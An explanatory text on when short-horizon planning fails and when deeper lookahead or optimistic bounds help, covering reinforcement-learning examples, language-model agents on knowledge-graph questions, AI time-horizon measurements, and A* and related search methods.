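In the dice game Pig, a player keeps rolling a die until they choose to end their turn or roll a 1. Rolls of 2 to 6 add to the turn's total, but a 1 wipes it out. Suppose the player wants the highest expected total for the turn. With x points so far, another roll changes the total by (20 − x)/6 on average, because the rolls of 2 to 6 add 20/6 to the expected total and the 1 subtracts x/6.

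If we count each change in the total as a reward, a myopic player rolls until the total reaches 20 and then stops, which is optimal. Below 20, the next roll gains on average, and whatever follows is worth at least zero because the player can always stop. From 20 on, each roll either raises the total or ends the turn, so no later roll gains on average either, and zero is the right estimate of future value.

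Statisticians call such a stopping problem monotone if, once another step no longer raises the expected score, no later step will either. A bonus can break this property. Suppose the player gets an extra 100 points for stopping with 30 or more. From a total of 20, a single roll can't reach 30, so the myopic player stops. But five rolls without a 1 always reach 30, and the chance of that is 40%. Rolling on is therefore worth at least 0.4 × 130 = 52 points, compared with 20 for stopping.

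In 1981 Matthew Sobel described another class of tasks that an agent can solve one step at a time. They meet three conditions:

- The reward is the sum of one part that depends only on the action and another that depends only on the state.
- The probabilities of the next state depend only on the action.
- The action with the highest total, as defined below, remains available in every state that it can lead to.

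An action's total is its own part of the reward plus γ times the expected state part of the next reward. The agent can credit the state part to the previous action because only that action influences it. Each total then depends on a single action, so the same action is best at every step.

A shop buys an item for 6 and sells it for 10. Each day customers want one, two or three of them with equal probability, unsold items can be sold later, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The action is the stock level after the morning's delivery. The delivery costs 6 times this level minus 6 times the stock already there, so the reward splits into an action part and a state part. An owner who ignores the value of leftovers would stock two items, because a third sells that day only a third of the time and brings in 3.33 on average, less than the 6 it costs. But each leftover saves 6 on tomorrow's delivery,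 which is worth 5.4 today. Including this saving, the third item is worth 3.33 + (2/3) × 5.4 = 6.93, which is more than it costs. A fourth would never sell the same day, so it is worth only 5.4, and the best stock level is three.

The best policy is therefore to restock to three items every morning, which is always possible because at least one item sells each day. This policy earns 8 a day on average, compared with 6.67 for the owner who stocks two. Crediting the saving to today is a form of reward shaping in which the potential is the purchase cost of the stock.

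### A short horizon as protection against a bad model

So far the agent has known how the world works. If it has to estimate this from data, errors in the estimates have more influence the further ahead it plans. Suppose an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 1 per step, or gamble. The gamble gives no reward now, then has a 20% chance of giving 3 per step forever and otherwise gives nothing. With γ = 0.99, staying is worth 100 and the gamble is worth 59.4.

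The agent doesn't know that the chance of success is 20%, but it has seen the results of two gambles. There is a 36% chance that at least one succeeded, in which case the agent estimates the chance of success at 50% or more and the gamble's value at 148.5 or more, so it gambles. If it plans with γ = 0.5 instead, staying is worth 2, and the gamble is worth only 1.5 after one success in two. This agent gambles by mistake only if both earlier gambles succeeded, which has a 4% chance. But if the true chance of success were 50%, gambling would be right, and the agent with γ = 0.5 would decline it 75% of the time.

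Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, prove a bound that captures both effects. Let h = 1/(1 − γ) be the planning horizon for the discount factor the agent plans with, and let H be the horizon for the true one. With rewards between 0 and R, and with the rewards but not the transitions known, the bound is

regret ≤ R(H − h) + 2Rh² √[ln(2SAN/δ) / 2n]

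The term R(H − h) bounds the loss from planning over too short a horizon, and is zero when h = H. The other term bounds the loss from errors in the model. It grows with the square of the horizon and shrinks as n increases. Here n is the number of samples of each action in each state, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the chance that the bound fails.

N is the number of policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0, N is 1 because only the policy that always takes the highest immediate reward can be optimal, so errors in the transition model can't mislead the agent. As γ approaches 1, almost every policy could be optimal, and the planner has more ways to overfit, that is, to fit noise in the data.

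If we ignore the slow change in the logarithm, the bound is smallest when h is a quarter of the inverse of the square root. The best horizon therefore grows with the square root of n, so four times as much data doubles it. For ten states, two actions and a true γ of 0.99, the logarithm is about 10, which gives:

| Samples of each action in each state | Best horizon (h) | Best γ for planning |
|---|---|---|
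| 2,000 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 8,000 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 50,000 | 25 | 0.96 |
| 800,000 | 100 | 0.99 |

Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, similarly find that the true γ minimises the bound with more than 900,000 samples. They also write that γ = 0 minimises it with fewer than 50,000, but the formula doesn't support this. At 50,000 samples and R = 1, the bound is 99 for γ = 0 and about 87.5 for γ = 0.96.

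Regret can't exceed 100 here, so 87.5 is a weak guarantee. The bound's shape is more useful than its numbers. Jiang and colleagues measured actual losses in 1,000 random tasks of this size, giving the agent 5 to 50 recorded trajectories of ten steps each. Intermediate horizons led to smaller losses than very short or very long ones. The best γ rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed between 0.4 and 0.65, far below the true 0.99.

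The same pattern appeared when the model was exact but the search was limited. In a game about collecting valuable rocks, a program that sampled possible futures before each move earned the most at an intermediate search depth. The best depth increased as the number of sampled futures rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

An agent can choose its horizon by cross-validation. It builds a model from part of the data, plans with several discount factors, and compares the resulting policies in a model built from the rest. In the random tasks, this came close to the best fixed γ for every amount of data. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) shows that an agent that meets a series of similar tasks can use data from earlier ones to plan further ahead in each new one, even if it gets no more samples per task.

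Poor observation can also favour a short horizon. Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random tasks with ten states and merged the states into fewer and fewer observations. For each version, they found the discount factor above which the best policy no longer changes. This threshold tended to fall as the agent could tell fewer states apart, and it was 0 with a single observation. That last result depends on the merged model treating the hidden states as equally likely whatever the agent did before. In the original task, even a blind agent can steer towards better states.

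They also trained agents to balance a pole on a cart. With exact sensors, the agents with the longest horizon did best. With moderate sensor noise, a shorter horizon could do better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task.

Recent systems that plan with learned models still use short horizons. In *HaM-World* (2026), the best horizon on four simulated control tasks was between 6 and 14 steps. Compared with the system's usual 6 steps, planning 20 steps ahead took at least three times as much computation and lowered the return on three of the four tasks by 9% to 86%.

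A single horizon may be too long in some states and too short in others. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets the horizon separately for each state, according to how much model error builds up around it. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) lets simulated futures run for many steps and cuts each one off when the model becomes too uncertain, so the agent can plan far ahead where its model is good.

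The best horizon also depends on how far apart the rewards are, even for an agent that learns without a model. Samiei and colleagues found that horizons of 16 to 32 steps worked best for collecting scattered items in a grid, while 128 worked best in four rooms with a large prize that disappears after a while. Their agent learns values for ten discount factors at once, and how much weight to give each in every state. It earned between 36 and 40 points in all three of their tasks, close to what the best single discount factor earned. In the four rooms it always reached the large prize, but in five of the runs it gave most weight to horizons that do worse on their own.

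## When does choosing by immediate reward go wrong?

Choosing by immediate reward commonly goes wrong in three ways. Taking a large early reward can prevent the agent from getting a larger one later, the path to a goal can begin with a penalty, and an action's only benefit can be information that the agent uses later. Lookahead solves all three problems only if it reaches far enough to include the later gain.

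### A reward now that costs more later

Suppose a baker can sell their only oven today for 500, or keep it and earn 100 a day for the next ten days. A myopic baker sells and ends up with 500 instead of 1,000. A baker who looks five days ahead is indifferent, and one who looks six days ahead keeps the oven. To choose correctly, the baker only needs to look far enough ahead for the earnings to exceed the sale price.

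Such mistakes are worst when the agent can't undo them. Lu, Mordatch and Abbeel (2019), in *Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning*, studied a simulated one-legged robot that had to hop at a target speed. The target changed without warning, and nobody put the robot upright after a fall. When the target rose, an agent trained with a standard learning algorithm tried to reach it and fell over, and on the ground it could neither hop nor learn much. The agent used an estimate of future value, but the change of target had made it badly wrong. Its reward averaged −2.42 per step, compared with 0.48 for Lu and colleagues' agent, which planned several steps ahead and used a learned estimate for what came after.

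### A cost on the way to the goal

Suppose an agent can either stay where it is, for a reward of 0, or take five steps to a goal. Each of the first four steps gives a reward of −1 and the fifth gives 10, so the running total is −1, −2, −3, −4 and then +6. An agent that adds up only the next four rewards stays, because −4 is worse than 0, while one that adds up all five goes, because +6 is better.

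An agent that uses a value estimate instead of zero can get stuck in the same way. *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration* (Bagatella and Martius, 2023) studies agents that get a reward only when they reach a goal. It defines a local optimum as a state whose estimated value is higher than that of every other state one step away, but lower than that of some state further off. The local optimum has depth k if the nearest state with a higher estimate is k + 1 steps away.

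For example, suppose a robot is in a state with an estimate of 8, and the only way to the goal leads through states with estimates of 6, 5, 6, 7 and 9. The nearest improvement is five steps away, so the depth is 4. With no rewards before the goal, an agent that plans H steps ahead picks the plan whose last state has the highest estimate. If H is 4, the best plan is to stay at 8, so the robot never leaves, but if H is 5, the best plan ends at 9.

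Bagatella and Martius prove the general rule that planning H steps ahead fails from a local optimum of depth H or more. The proof assumes that the agent has an exact model, always finds the best plan, can stay where it is, and stays when there is a tie. They also prove that an agent reaches a state with a higher estimate if H is greater than the depth of every local optimum. This second result also requires that outcomes are predictable and that the agent carries out its whole plan before making a new one. An agent that replans after every step may keep putting off leaving, as in the earlier example of the road to a prize.

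In these tasks the optimal value V* has no local optima. There is no reward before the goal, so V* in each state is γ times V* in the best next state. The best next state therefore always has a higher value, so an agent that follows V* keeps moving, and any local optima it gets stuck in come from errors in its estimate of V*.

Bagatella and Martius tested this on four simulated tasks, with value estimates learned from about two hours of recorded exploration. Planning ahead usually reached more goals than a network trained to pick the best next step. But planning wasn't enough in a large maze and a task that required pressing buttons in the right order, where some local optima were too deep for the planner to escape. Bagatella and Martius fixed most of these optima by calculating each long-range value from a chain of short-range values, which are more accurate.

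No fixed depth is enough for every task. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, prove this with a series of forks. At each fork, both paths pay nothing for k steps, and then one of them pays R. An agent that looks k steps ahead finds no difference between the paths, and if it breaks ties the wrong way it misses every reward. In a task of T steps it loses

R × (T − 1)/(k + 1), rounded down to a whole number of rewards

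With T = 101 and R = 1, an agent that looks 4 steps ahead loses 20, and one that looks 9 steps ahead loses 10.

### Information that pays only later

In the Tiger problem, a standard test for planners, a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives +10. Listening gives a reward of −1 and correctly indicates which door hides the tiger 85% of the time.

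In *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) ran an agent with a one-listen lookahead on this problem. Opening a door at random is worth −45 on average. Opening one after a single listen is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so the agent listens once. It then assigns no value to a second listen, because if the result agrees with the first, it opens the same door, and if the result disagrees, both doors are equally likely again and switching gains nothing. The agent therefore opens a door at only 85% confidence, and its reward averaged −7.98.

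A planner that looked two listens ahead would have kept listening, because listening again, and once more if the results disagree, is worth about 2.1 after subtracting the penalty for each listen. A planner that looked six steps ahead listened about four times, chose the right door in 99.5% of episodes and earned an average reward of 5.15.

(An agent that compares only immediate rewards does better here by accident. Listening costs 1, so it keeps listening until opening a door is worth more than −1. By then it is 97% sure, and it averages about 4.)

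The required depth can grow with the number of possibilities. In another of Cooper and Velasquez's tasks, a target is hidden in one of 64 cells. Each scan costs 1 and indicates which half of the cells contains the target, with 80% accuracy. A correct guess pays 10 and a wrong one costs 50. Each new scan multiplies the chance that the best guess is right by 1.6, which gives:

| Scans before guessing | Chance that the guess is right | Expected gain over guessing now | Cost of the scans |
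|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.56 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.0% | 1.46 | 2 |
| 3 | 6.4% | 2.90 | 3 |
| 4 | 10.2% | 5.21 | 4 |

Scanning is worthwhile only if the agent considers at least four scans together. A planner with a horizon of two always guessed immediately, without scanning, and found the target in 1.5% of episodes, or about one in 64.

To fix this, Cooper and Velasquez reward the agent immediately for each test, based on how much the test is expected to reduce its uncertainty. With this bonus and the same horizon, an agent scanned about 18 times per episode and found the target 74% of the time. The bonus resembles a shaping reward whose potential is the agent's certainty. But the potential doesn't return to zero at the end, so the agent keeps a reward for being certain and may test too much. In a task where the reward was 1 for a right answer and -1 for a wrong one, the agent with the bonus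 averaged 0.39 and the plain planner averaged 0.49.

They also varied the discount factor. In their diagnosis task, the agent has two tests for telling four conditions apart. In their bandit task, it can inspect four options before choosing one. The table gives the share of 500 episodes in which each agent chose correctly:

| γ | Diagnosis, plain planner | Diagnosis, with bonus | Bandit, plain planner | Bandit, with bonus |
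|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 88.0% | 86.4% | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| 0.95 | 88.2% | 89.2% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| 0.99 | 90.2% | 97.2% | 63.6% | 85.6% |
| 1.00 | 89.6% | 97.4% | 70.0% | 86.2% |

The bonus helps only when γ is 0.99 or more. At γ = 0.90, the agent with the bonus ran about six tests per diagnosis instead of ten. Each test reduces the reward immediately, while the better diagnosis it allows is worth less with every step of delay. Cooper and Velasquez conclude that heavy discounting makes both agents effectively myopic. But the plain planner did little better without discounting. It searched only three steps ahead in the diagnosis task and two in the bandit task, so its search depth probably limited it more than γ did. In the Tiger problem, both agents succeeded at least 99% of the time at every γ.

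A value estimate that covers more future steps can still leave out the value of information. For example, an upper bound calculated as if the agent will soon know the state gives no value to finding it out.

### Traps for language-model agents

Wang and colleagues argue that language-model agents fail at long tasks for the same reason myopic planners do. They say an agent that reasons step by step picks whichever next action has the best local score, without working out where that action leads.

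They tested this on questions that an agent answers by walking through a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which links such as "father" or "plays for" connect people, places and things. One set of questions, WebQSP, usually takes one or two links to answer, and another, CWQ, usually takes two to four. The researchers gave the agent a part of the graph that was certain to contain a path to the answer, so a missing fact could not cause a failure. In the main diagnostic tests they used the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the same scores throughout, and compared three ways of choosing:

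- single step: take the action with the highest score
- beam search: keep the eight partial paths with the highest total scores, extend each by one link, and repeat
- lookahead: follow each possible action for two steps and take the one with the highest total score

They also looked for traps at the first step. A trap is an action that scores among the highest but leads to a place from which the answer is unreachable or much further away than by another route. Suppose the question is which team a footballer's father coached. The link "plays for" may score highly because it leads to a team, but the agent should follow "father" first.

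The table shows how often each method chose a trap and how often it still found the answer after its first wrong step. The last row shows FLARE, a deeper planner that Wang and colleagues designed.

| Method | Chose a trap, CWQ | Chose a trap, WebQSP | Recovered, CWQ | Recovered, WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 56.3% | 51.8% | 5.2% | 6.1% |
| Beam search | 72.4% | 69.9% | 11.1% | 12.9% |
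| Lookahead | 24.7% | 18.9% | 21.4% | 26.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 14.6% | 29.6% | 31.7% |

The researchers selected traps for their high scores, so these rates don't measure how often such agents go wrong in ordinary use. The comparison between methods is more informative. Looking two steps ahead with the same scores cut the trap rate by more than half.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the first step causes the later failures by forcing every method to start with either a correct action or a trap. The methods all performed equally well after a correct start and all failed after a trap. The failures were partly guaranteed, since some traps make the answer unreachable. The equal performance after a correct start is stronger evidence that the first choice matters most, although these questions involve few other choices.

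### Why a wider beam does not help

Wang and colleagues also prove three propositions about agents that choose by a local score. Proposition 3.1 states that such an agent's total reward can fall short of the best policy's by any amount. Suppose the score ranks action a above action b. We can then build a task in which neither action gives any reward at first. Action a leads to a room where the only remaining action gives a reward of 0, and b leads to a room where the only remaining action gives a reward of M. The agent takes a and gets 0, while the best policy takes b and gets M, which can be as large as we like.

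The proof fixes the score first and then builds a task where choosing by that score fails. It therefore applies to scores that don't depend on what happens after the action in that task. If the score were the optimal action value Q*, the agent would choose b without any lookahead.

Proposition 3.2 extends the result to beam search. If a beam keeps eight paths and the first step offers nine decoys that score 1 and one good action that scores 0, the beam keeps only decoys and drops the good action before the search reaches its reward of M. A beam of any width can fail this way, because a task can have more decoys than the beam can hold.

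Even a beam wide enough for all ten paths would fail here if it chose the path with the highest total score. The local score gives no credit for M, so the good path totals 0 and each decoy totals 1. Comparing more paths by the same misleading score may also explain why beam search chose traps more often than the single-step agent did. Beam search still found more answers overall, partly because it recovered from its mistakes about twice as often.

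According to Proposition 3.3, in some tasks an agent that follows the local score gets nothing, while an agent with one step of lookahead gets the best return. The proof uses the two rooms again. The lookahead agent simulates each action and the one after it, finds M behind b, and takes b. Since this counts two rewards, it would be two steps of lookahead as counted for the forks above. The lookahead agent also has the true rewards and knows where each action leads, while the other agent has only the local score. It therefore succeeds because it has better information about the future as well as a different way of choosing.

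### What deeper planning added

FLARE stands for "future-aware lookahead with reward estimation". Before each move, a language model proposes up to eight actions, and the planner simulates 16 possible continuations, each up to three steps long. A language model scores each continuation as a whole. For each action, the planner averages the scores of the continuations that include it. Of the possible first actions, it takes the one with the highest average, then plans again from the new state.

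Wang and colleagues ran the four methods with four models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, in two existing agent frameworks. They added a third set of questions, GrailQA. The average share of correct answers was:

| Questions | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ | 59.8% | 63.3% | 66.5% | 71.8% |
| WebQSP | 78.2% | 81.8% | 84.7% | 89.9% |
| GrailQA | 76.5% | 79.0% | 81.6% | 87.8% |

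The smallest model with FLARE beat GPT-4o with single-step choice in five of six comparisons and was 0.1 points behind in the sixth. FLARE used about 21,000 tokens per question with the smallest model, far more than a single-step agent needs. Giving the single-step agent a larger budget barely helped.

Lookahead explains only part of these gains, because FLARE also scores by comparing whole continuations, while the other methods add up scores for single steps. Plain lookahead is a cleaner test, and it accounts for roughly half of the improvement over single-step choice.

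FLARE's remaining failures were mostly of other kinds, such as looping or stopping too early. The method also worked outside knowledge graphs. On 200 household tasks in a text-based simulation, adding FLARE to ReAct, a common method that alternates reasoning and action, raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 61.3% to 77.8%.

### Do current agents still plan myopically?

Wang and colleagues draw the general conclusion that better step-by-step reasoning cannot make up for a lack of planning, but their evidence covers small or older models, and their theory treats reasoning as choosing by a local score. A model can also look ahead within its reasoning text. Before choosing a link, it can write out where each one leads and reject the dead ends, so its choice depends on later consequences even though it takes one action at a time.

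Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect by bringing a model's preferences closer to Q*. In the household tasks, a model trained this way that reasoned before acting succeeded 77.4% of the time, compared with 77.8% for FLARE. Wang and colleagues count this model as having partial lookahead.

More recent evidence comes from METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit that measures agents' time horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) describes an agent's time horizon as the time a human needs for software tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of solving. In January 2026, shortly before Wang and colleagues' paper appeared, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR published new results that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,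 Shetty et al., 2026). By then, leading models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimated 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The estimated doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

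An agent that behaved like the single-step one on the knowledge graph would struggle with even 17 hours of work. That agent made its first mistake within two steps on average and recovered about 5% of the time. Suppose a long task takes 500 decisions and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. To succeed half the time, the agent can leave a mistake uncorrected only about once in 720 decisions. Current agents must either avoid most traps or get out of them.

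These results contradict the claim that agents that reason step by step can't stay on course through long tasks, but they don't show where the foresight comes from. A software agent can run tests, read the errors and undo a bad change, so many of its mistakes are reversible, unlike the baker's sale. Human working time also doesn't measure lookahead depth, because a week of work may consist of many short pieces, each with its own check, that an agent could complete without looking far ahead.

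An agent that chooses by a score that leaves out later consequences can still lose any amount, and searching more widely with the same score doesn't fix this. Agents may come closest to this situation in work where success is slow to confirm, because reinforcement learning is harder to apply there. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such weaknesses in METR's results. METR's staff judged none of the new AI evaluations designed by models to be useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Short-sightedness might explain the first failure, since a test's usefulness becomes clear only after people use it. It is less likely to explain the second, because scoring an argument is a single judgement with no later steps to plan for.

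## Why do optimistic bounds work in search when the rules are known?

In the running example, the optimist had to try C before it moved on to D, the best action. A planner that knows the rules can avoid trying C by calculating before it acts. It works out what follows C and lowers C's total from 12 to 3. D now has the highest total, 11, so the planner works out what follows D and lowers its total to 10. B is worth at most 8 and A at most 5, so D must be the best action, and the planner doesn't need to work out what follows B.

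A pessimistic planner doing the same calculations would still choose B, because D's lower bound gives it no reason to examine D. Unlike lower bounds, upper bounds can rule out options that a planner hasn't examined.

### A* on a small map

A* (pronounced "A-star") uses upper bounds in this way to find the cheapest path through a network. Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published it in 1968, during a project to build a mobile robot called Shakey. For each partial path, A* adds up

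f = g + h

where g is the cost of the path so far and h, the heuristic, is an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. A* keeps a list of partial paths. It repeatedly removes the path with the lowest f and adds every way of extending it by one link. When the path it removes ends at the goal, it stops.

Suppose three roads lead from the start to the towns X, Y and Z, and each town has one road to the goal:

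| Town | Cost from the start (g) | Heuristic (h) | f | True remaining cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Y | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Z | 5 | 8 | 13 | 9 |

A* first removes X, which has the lowest f, and finds a path to the goal that costs 2 + 9 = 11. It doesn't stop yet, because a path through Y might cost as little as 8. It then removes Y and finds a path that costs 4 + 5 = 9. This is now the lowest f on the list, so A* removes that path and stops. It never follows the road from Z, because any path through Z costs at least 13.

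The heuristic h in this example is admissible, meaning it never overstates the remaining cost. If we write costs as negative rewards, V* is minus the true remaining cost, so −h is an optimistic estimate, at or above V*. On a road map, straight-line distance is admissible because it is the length of the shortest route in an easier problem where cars can drive across fields.

An admissible heuristic guarantees that the first path A* completes, meaning the first goal path it removes from the list, is a cheapest one. Let C* be the cost of the best path. Until A* stops, its list always contains some first part of a best path. At the beginning this is the start itself, and whenever A* removes such a part, it adds the next link. For this partial path,

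f = g + h ≤ g + true remaining cost = C*

When A* removes a path that has reached the goal, the estimated remaining cost h is zero, so f is the path's full cost. A* chose this path over a partial path along an optimal route, whose f is at most the optimal cost C* because h never overestimates. The chosen path therefore costs at most C*, and since no path costs less than C*, it is optimal.

If h overstates some costs, A* may return a worse path, but the proof still limits how much worse. For example, if the heuristic for Y were 8 instead of 4, Y's f would be 12, and A* would return the path through X, which costs 11, instead of the path through Y, which costs 9. If h never overstates by more than ε, the partial path's f is at most C* + ε, so the path A* returns costs at most ε more than the best one. The error counts only once because A* works out the whole path before moving. A greedy agent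 relies on the estimate each time it moves, so it can lose 2ε at every step. Understating the remaining cost makes the search longer but doesn't make the path worse.

Many heuristics also satisfy a stricter condition called consistency. Along any link, h falls by no more than the link's cost. A* then never has to examine the same place twice, and it does the same work as a search without a heuristic on a map where the link from x to y costs

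d(x, y) + h(y) − h(x)

Here d(x, y) is the original cost. Changing the costs this way is reward shaping with −h as the potential and γ = 1. The cost of every path from start to goal falls by the heuristic value of the start, so the lowest-cost path stays the same. If that value is 6 in the example, the paths through X, Y and Z cost 5, 3 and 8 on the new map.

### The price of a loose bound

The guarantee holds for any heuristic that never overstates, including h = 0. But a looser heuristic makes A* examine more places. Suppose a robot on an open square grid wants to reach a cell ten steps to the east. It can move north, south, east or west, and each step costs 1. The true remaining cost is the number of steps east or west plus the number of steps north or south. The table shows how many cells A* has to examine before it reaches the goal:

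| Heuristic | Cells examined |
|---|---|
| True remaining cost | 10 |
| Half the true remaining cost | at least 43 |
| Zero | at least 181 |

With a heuristic of zero, A* examines every cell less than ten steps away in any direction, including those to the west. On a grid, the number of cells examined grows with the square of the distance. In a puzzle where every position leads to several new ones, the number of positions examined grows exponentially. A Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, so a weak heuristic makes hard positions unsolvable in practice.

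Any search that uses the same bound and guarantees the cheapest path must examine every place whose f is below C*. If it skipped one, it couldn't rule out a link from that place to the goal that costs exactly h, which would make the path through it cheaper than C*. Dechter and Pearl proved a result of this kind in 1985 for consistent heuristics. To examine fewer places, a planner needs a tighter bound or has to accept a worse path.

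### Weighted A*

Weighted A*, which Ira Pohl introduced in 1970, accepts a worse path. It multiplies the heuristic by a factor w greater than 1:

f = g + w h

In the example with three towns and w = 2, X has f = 2 + 8 = 10 and Y has f = 4 + 8 = 12. The search removes X, finds the path that costs 11, and stops because 11 is less than 12. It examines one town instead of two, but returns a path that costs 11 instead of 9.

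The inflated heuristic may overstate the remaining cost, but the overstatement is limited. For the first part of a best path,

g + w h ≤ w (g + h) ≤ w C*

so by the same argument as before, the path that the search returns costs at most w times the best. In the example the limit is 18, and the actual cost is 11.

Sometimes inflation costs nothing. On the grid, doubling the heuristic that was half the true cost makes it exact. The search then examines 10 cells instead of at least 43 and still finds a shortest path, although the guarantee promises only that the path has at most 20 steps. Inflation works well when a heuristic understates all costs by a similar factor. A planner with limited time can start with a large w to get some path quickly and then lower w for as long as time allows. (A planner that keeps both an upper and a lower bound can also work out how far its current plan might be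 from the best one.)

### Acting while the estimates fall

A* finishes its plan before the agent moves, and it assumes that each action has only one possible result. Real-time dynamic programming (Barto et al., 1995) does neither. The agent starts with an optimistic value for every state. In each state it visits, it takes the action with the highest total of expected next reward and expected value of the next state, and it replaces the current state's value with that total.

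Suppose an agent chooses between two doors and then collects a reward in the room behind the door. The left room pays 0.3 and the right room pays 0.8. Rewards never exceed 1, so the agent starts with a value of 1 for each room and 2 for the hallway. It repeats the task many times:

| Attempt | Door | Reward | Hallway value afterwards | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 2 | 1 | 1 |
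| 1 | Left | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 2 | Right | 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 | Right | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The agent makes one mistake, which loses it 0.5 in reward, and then always chooses the door on the right. If all values had started at zero, it would have gone left once, raised the left room's value to 0.3, and gone left forever. It knows the rules but looks only one step ahead, so it would never have worked out the right room's reward.

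Efroni, Merlis and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Regret Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Greedy Policies*, proved how much such an agent can lose. They considered tasks with S states, H steps per attempt and rewards between 0 and 1. The values stay upper bounds, because an update that uses upper bounds for the next states gives an upper bound for the present one. They also never rise. Efroni and colleagues then showed that in each attempt,

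value of the starting state − expected return = expected total fall in the values along the path

In the first attempt above, the hallway's value was 2 and the agent received 0.3, a difference of 1.7. The hallway's value fell by 1 and the left room's by 0.7, which also adds up to 1.7.

The agent's regret is at most the difference on the left, because the starting value is an upper bound on the best return. So whenever the agent loses reward, some values fall by at least as much in expectation. But the values can't fall forever. There is one for each state and step, so there are SH of them, and each can fall from at most H to zero. The total expected regret is therefore at most

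SH²

no matter how many attempts the agent makes. With 100 states and 10 steps this is 10,000, so over a million attempts the agent loses at most 0.01 per attempt on average.

Efroni and colleagues extended the idea to agents that have to learn the rules, where optimism also has to cover what the agent doesn't know yet. Existing algorithms such as UCRL2 and EULER recalculate the value of every state before each attempt. The new versions update only the states the agent visits, by looking one step ahead. Their regret bounds grow at the same rate as those of the full planners, which for EULER is the square root of HSAT, where H is the number of steps per attempt, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the total number of steps. No algorithm can beat that rate in the worst case, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The computation per attempt falls by a factor of S, so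 a task with 1,000 states needs about a thousandth of the computation.

Equal bounds don't guarantee equal results in every task. With one-step updates, the effect of a bad outcome moves back only one state per visit, so in the door example the hallway's value took an extra attempt to fall from 1 to 0.8.

### Learning a heuristic

The SH² bound doesn't help with a Rubik's Cube, which has too many states to visit. A planner needs a heuristic that generalises from some positions to others, which a neural network can learn. DeepCubeA, a system from 2019, trained a network on random positions of the cube. It set the target for each position to the cost of one move plus the network's estimate for the best next position, then used the network as the heuristic in a weighted A* search.

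Hadar, Agostinelli and Shperberg (2025), in *Beyond Single-Step Updates*, found two weaknesses in this training. In each target, only the cost of one move is exact, and the rest is an estimate. The random training positions also differ from those a search encounters, because a search favors positions with low estimates. If the network badly underestimates the cost in some region, the search explores much of that region before moving elsewhere.

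One such position comes from a sliding puzzle with 35 tiles. Nearly all the tiles are in place, and the network with one-step training estimated that 3.1 moves remained. But each move shifts one tile by one square, and the misplaced tiles are 7 squares from their places in total, so solving the puzzle takes at least 7 moves. Taking the larger of 3.1 and 7 would have improved the estimate. Networks that Hadar and colleagues trained with their own method gave estimates between 14.6 and 16.3.

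The method runs a short search from each random position, examining 10, 50 or 100 positions. The target for each examined position is the lowest total of the exact path length to the edge of the search plus the network's estimate there. In one example, the goal is three moves away, but the lowest estimate among the neighbouring positions is 5. A one-step update adds one move to that estimate and gives 6, while the short search reaches the goal and gives 3.

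Hadar and colleagues compared the methods on the cube, the sliding puzzle and Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light also switches its neighbours. All searches used a weight equivalent to w = 1.67 and had ten minutes per problem. On Lights Out, the heuristic from one-step training solved between 4.7% and 13.2% of the problems, and the new heuristics did consistently better. On the cube, when the search examined one position at a time, the one-step heuristic solved 68.8% of the problems and generated about a hundred times as many positions as the best new heuristics did. When the search examined thousands of positions at once, the gap persisted on the cube but shrank on the sliding puzzle, because such a search tries almost every nearby position whichever heuristic it uses.

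A variant that took its training positions from short searches but kept the one-step targets beat the full method on the cube, so much of the gain on that puzzle came from the choice of training positions. Longer searches weren't always better. Some heuristics trained with searches of 50 or 100 positions failed on a few cubes that heuristics trained with searches of 10 positions could solve.

None of these networks is guaranteed to be admissible. They can overestimate costs, so neither the optimality proof for A* nor the factor-of-w bound applies to the paths they find.

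### Planning as if luck were certain

When actions have random results, a planner can relax the problem by assuming that it gets to choose the result. This gives a valid upper bound, but acting on it can lead to very poor decisions. Suppose an agent can take a sure 50 or a 10% chance of 100. A planner that treats the best result as certain values the gamble at 100 and takes it, although it is worth only 10 on average.

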